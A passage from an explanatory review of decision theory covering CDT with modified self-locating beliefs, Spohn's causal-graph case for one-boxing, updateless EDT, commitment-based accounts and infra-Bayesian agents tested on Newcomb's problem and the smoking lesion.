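This is zero when p is about 0.99983, so a participant who randomises with that probability has no reason to regret either result. The real participant then expects $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if everyone always took one box. But when p is 0, the formula gives −$250. A participant who expects all her counterparts to take both boxes should do the same, because her single vote can't change the majority. The real participant then gets $1,000. CDT therefore permits both the better and the worse policy in this case.

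### Beliefs about who one is

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) asked whether a CDT agent can always use this approach to justify the policy with the highest prior expected utility, by adjusting her self-locating beliefs (her beliefs about which individual she is and where she is).

One of their examples is a predictor who is right 75% of the time. She tosses a coin, fills the box at random if it lands heads, and simulates the agent if it lands tails. The agent could therefore be the simulation, but philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities in such cases, most famously in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice. "Halfers" would keep heads and tails equally likely, which gives the agent a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" count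 the expected number of agents in each position. There are 1.5 agents on average, 0.5 of them simulated, so the chance is 1/3.

A CDT agent takes one box on either view, but the thirder's sum has a useful property. She values one-boxing over two-boxing by:

(1/3) × $1,000,000 − (2/3) × $1,000 = about $332,667

Multiplying this by the 1.5 agents gives $499,000, which is exactly how much more a policy of one-boxing is worth in advance ($750,000 against $251,000). In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved that in problems where everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of her, CDT always permits the policy that is best in advance, provided she forms her beliefs as a thirder does.

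Cooper and colleagues wanted to cover looser kinds of dependence. In their main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, Theodora. Theodora must choose twice, because a drug makes her forget the first occasion, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability:

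1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in just this way if she simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being a simulation and applies CDT. Each twin gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and her twin gets nothing. CDT then permits three policies:

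| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 2.19 |
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |

CDT permits both the best available policy and the worst because the agent considers only how changing a single act would affect the result, given her policy. In effect, she checks whether the slope of her expected utility is zero, which is true at the minimum as well as the maximum.

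Some kinds of dependence don't match any finite number of simulations. Cooper and colleagues handle these by considering only how the other party responds to small changes in the agent's policy, and they set the agent's self-locating beliefs to fit. They prove that CDT then permits the best policy whenever the dependence is differentiable, meaning roughly that it has no jumps or sharp corners. They also prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs can guarantee this for every dependence that jumps. The guarantee doesn't cover a predictor who fills the box for anyone at least as likely to take one box as two, because the prediction jumps when the probability of taking one box reaches 50%.

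This generality requires the agent to hold some odd beliefs. Because the prediction will match what she does, she must think that she might be part of the predictor, even if the predictor never simulates her. She may even have to ignore what she can see. If the twins wear differently coloured shoes, she can tell which twin she is by looking at her feet, and the argument for cooperating then fails unless she ignores that knowledge.

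The general method also no longer gives a clear answer on smoking. Cooper and colleagues judge policies in advance by conditioning on them, as EDT does, without specifying why anything else varies with the policy. If a policy of smoking were evidence of the lesion, their method could treat the lesion as one more thing that depends on the agent. She would then have to assign some probability to being the lesion, and at the usual stakes she would refrain from smoking. She can fairly reply that nobody could seriously wonder whether she is a lesion, but the same reply applies to a predictor's table of statistics.

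### Putting the decision into the causal graph

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argued that a causal theorist should take one box even if she has no doubt about who she is. He had been a two-boxer since 1976 and had accepted the usual excuse that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to think that "this must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality."

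His argument adds what he calls the decision situation to the causal graph. This is the agent's whole state of mind in deciding, including her beliefs, her desires and the intention she forms. Ellery Eells had already drawn such a graph for Newcomb's problem:

Earlier cause → Decision situation → Act

Earlier cause → Prediction

An agent who knows her own decision situation learns nothing more about the earlier cause from her act, so Eells concluded that she should take both boxes. Spohn's change is to make the decision situation itself the common cause:

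Decision situation → Act → Payoff

Decision situation → Prediction → Payoff

If the way the agent decides influences the prediction, she should decide to take one box and then carry out her decision. Every arrow in the causal graph represents ordinary causation. If the graph omits the decision situation, which is a common cause of the act and the prediction, an arrow seems to run from the act back to the prediction. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow".

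Spohn finds the argument clearer in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you can foresee this, it seems that you can't sincerely intend to. Spohn replies that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. On his account, you decide before midnight because the money outweighs the illness, and at noon you drink without further thought.

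Spohn applies the same test to smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, the agent should smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational agent would avoid having the desire, and so would not smoke. The lesion in the usual version of the problem works like the gene, so Spohn's agent smokes in that problem and takes one box in Newcomb's.

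Spohn admits that timing is the weak point. The predictor has finished before the agent starts to deliberate, so her decision can affect the prediction only if she was already committed. He suggests that by deliberating she discovers she was committed to one-boxing all along, much as someone who has never thought about polar bears in Africa already believes there are none. Neal objects that people can reconsider a long-held view and change their minds. Eells's graph would describe an agent who did so, and on that graph causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes.

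Spohn's graph has the same shape as FDT's, but has a state of mind where FDT's has a function. It applies to any predictor who detects the agent's commitment, whether by simulating her or by knowing her well. But it gives her no reason to cooperate with a psychological twin, because each twin has her own decision situation and neither causes the other's. Roland Poellinger's reply to Spohn, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, also reaches one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

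### EDT with policies chosen in advance

Updateless EDT, which MacDermott and colleagues suggested as a substitute for FDT, is the version of UDT in which the agent conditions on having a policy instead of intervening on it. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and the tickle defence often lets her smoke in the smoking lesion. If the lesion affects smoking only through a desire she can notice, having the policy "smoke if I love smoking" is no evidence of the lesion, so she adopts it.

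Ordinary EDT agents must know themselves well enough to smoke but not well enough to foresee their choice of boxes. Choosing a policy eases this difficulty because the lesion changes an input to the policy, while the predictor responds to the policy itself. The agent must still be unsure which policy she will choose, or conditioning on the alternatives is again a problem.

Updateless EDT shares UDT's advice on counterfactual mugging and Bomb, and its dependence on the prior. It differs from FDT when a policy is evidence of something that the policy doesn't influence. Consider Neal's lesion that changes which decision rule people follow. Suppose that 30% of people with a policy of smoking have the lesion, compared with 10% of people with a policy of refraining. With the original stakes and cancer rates, the policies are worth:

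Smoke: 0.696 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $697,000

Refrain: 0.892 × $1,000,000 = $892,000

The updateless EDT agent refrains from smoking, while an FDT agent smokes. The tickle defence can't change the EDT agent's choice because the lesion produces no desire for her to notice.

The same feature lets updateless EDT recommend taking one box against more kinds of predictors. Cooper and colleagues mention one who reads the agent's DNA at birth. An agent who plans by EDT takes one box however late she makes her plan. An agent who plans by CDT after she is born takes both boxes, because her plan can't change her genes. An FDT agent also takes both if the genes don't depend on the output of her decision function. Someone who wants to take one box whenever the predictor is accurate may therefore prefer updateless EDT. But the genes are related to her policy in the same way as the lesion that changes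 decision rules, so she can't easily take the genes into account while ignoring the lesion.

### Commitment and concern for others

A causal theorist can also leave CDT as it is and attribute the appeal of one-boxing to loyalty to one's past self. Under CDT, an agent should bind herself before a predictor examines her. She can't foresee every such problem, so she has a causal reason to make one general resolution now, to do whatever it would have been best to bind herself to do beforehand. If she can keep it, she will take one box, pay Parfit's driver and refuse to pay blackmailers whose predictions are good enough. She will also smoke, because she never had a causal reason to bind herself not to.

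This gives much the same advice as FDT without claiming that each act is rational when the time comes. In front of the boxes, she can agree with the two-boxer that leaving the $1,000 gains her nothing, and still leave it because she resolved to. People keep to earlier decisions, such as getting up early, when they no longer feel like it, but whether anyone could do so when facing a bomb is a psychological question.

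A CDT agent has a causal reason to make the resolution only for predictions that come after it, so she would exclude earlier ones. Otherwise, she would be honouring commitments that she never had a causal reason to make. She would have reason to pay Omega only if she had made the resolution before Omega predicted her choice and before she knew how the coin landed.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* proposes an alternative, a CDT agent who cares about others, that also handles the twin case. A resolution alone does not, because it has no effect on someone in another room. Schwarz credits Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* with fuller accounts of the idea. His agent normally still takes both boxes, because nobody else gains if she leaves the $1,000 behind. In Neal's scenario, however, a participant who might be a simulation takes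 one box so that somebody else gets more money, and Schwarz's unselfish agent would do the same.

### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, is a theory for agents who can't describe the world exactly. A Bayesian agent gives each model of the world a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also keep a set of models without saying how likely each one is. It judges a policy by how well it would do under the least favourable model:

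Choose the policy π with the highest value of min E(U | π, m), where the minimum is over all models m in the set

After an observation, the agent carries forward, as a fixed amount, the value of the possibilities it has ruled out, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. UDT has a similar aim.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability of taking one box, and the predictor read that probability before making a prediction. The average payoffs for always taking one box and always taking both are:

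| Predictor's accuracy | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 55% | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 75% | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $1.00 |

One-boxing has the higher expected reward when the predictor is more than 55% accurate, and at exactly 55% every policy is equally good. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy, taking both boxes below 55% and one box above, and earned the corresponding reward.

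Aryal and colleagues say that their agent takes one box "for the correct reason", whereas EDT misrepresents the causal structure and can go wrong in similar problems. Their experiment does not distinguish their agent from an EDT agent, which has the same 55% threshold with these prizes and would have earned the same money. Aryal and colleagues did not test the smoking lesion. They gave their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Because the agent had only one model to consider, its worst-case expected reward was the same as its expected reward in that model. It took one box because the model made the prediction depend on its policy, and any agent that compared policies by expected reward in that model would have done the same.

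The worst-case rule matters when the agent doesn't know the predictor's accuracy. Suppose it knows only that the accuracy is between 52% and 90%. Always taking one box guarantees an average of at least $5.20, and always taking both guarantees at least $2.00. Tossing a fair coin to decide averages $5.50 at any accuracy, because the predictor is then equally likely to predict either choice. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore tosses the coin. If it knew that the accuracy was at least 60%, it would always take one box.

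This caution can substantially reduce the agent's reward. In another experiment, the agent had to choose repeatedly between two gambles without knowing whether the one that usually paid better could lose 1,000. When most worlds were dangerous, the cautious agent's median shortfall from the best policy was 9.6, against 609.6 for a Bayesian agent that wrongly thought danger unlikely. When most worlds were safe, its shortfall was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

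An infra-Bayesian agent can both take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose it doesn't know how likely it is to have the lesion, so it allows every probability, whatever its policy. In the worst case it certainly has the lesion, so smoking is worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000, and it smokes. But if its designer let the probability of the lesion vary with the policy, as the prediction does in the experiment, the same worst-case rule could lead it to refrain.
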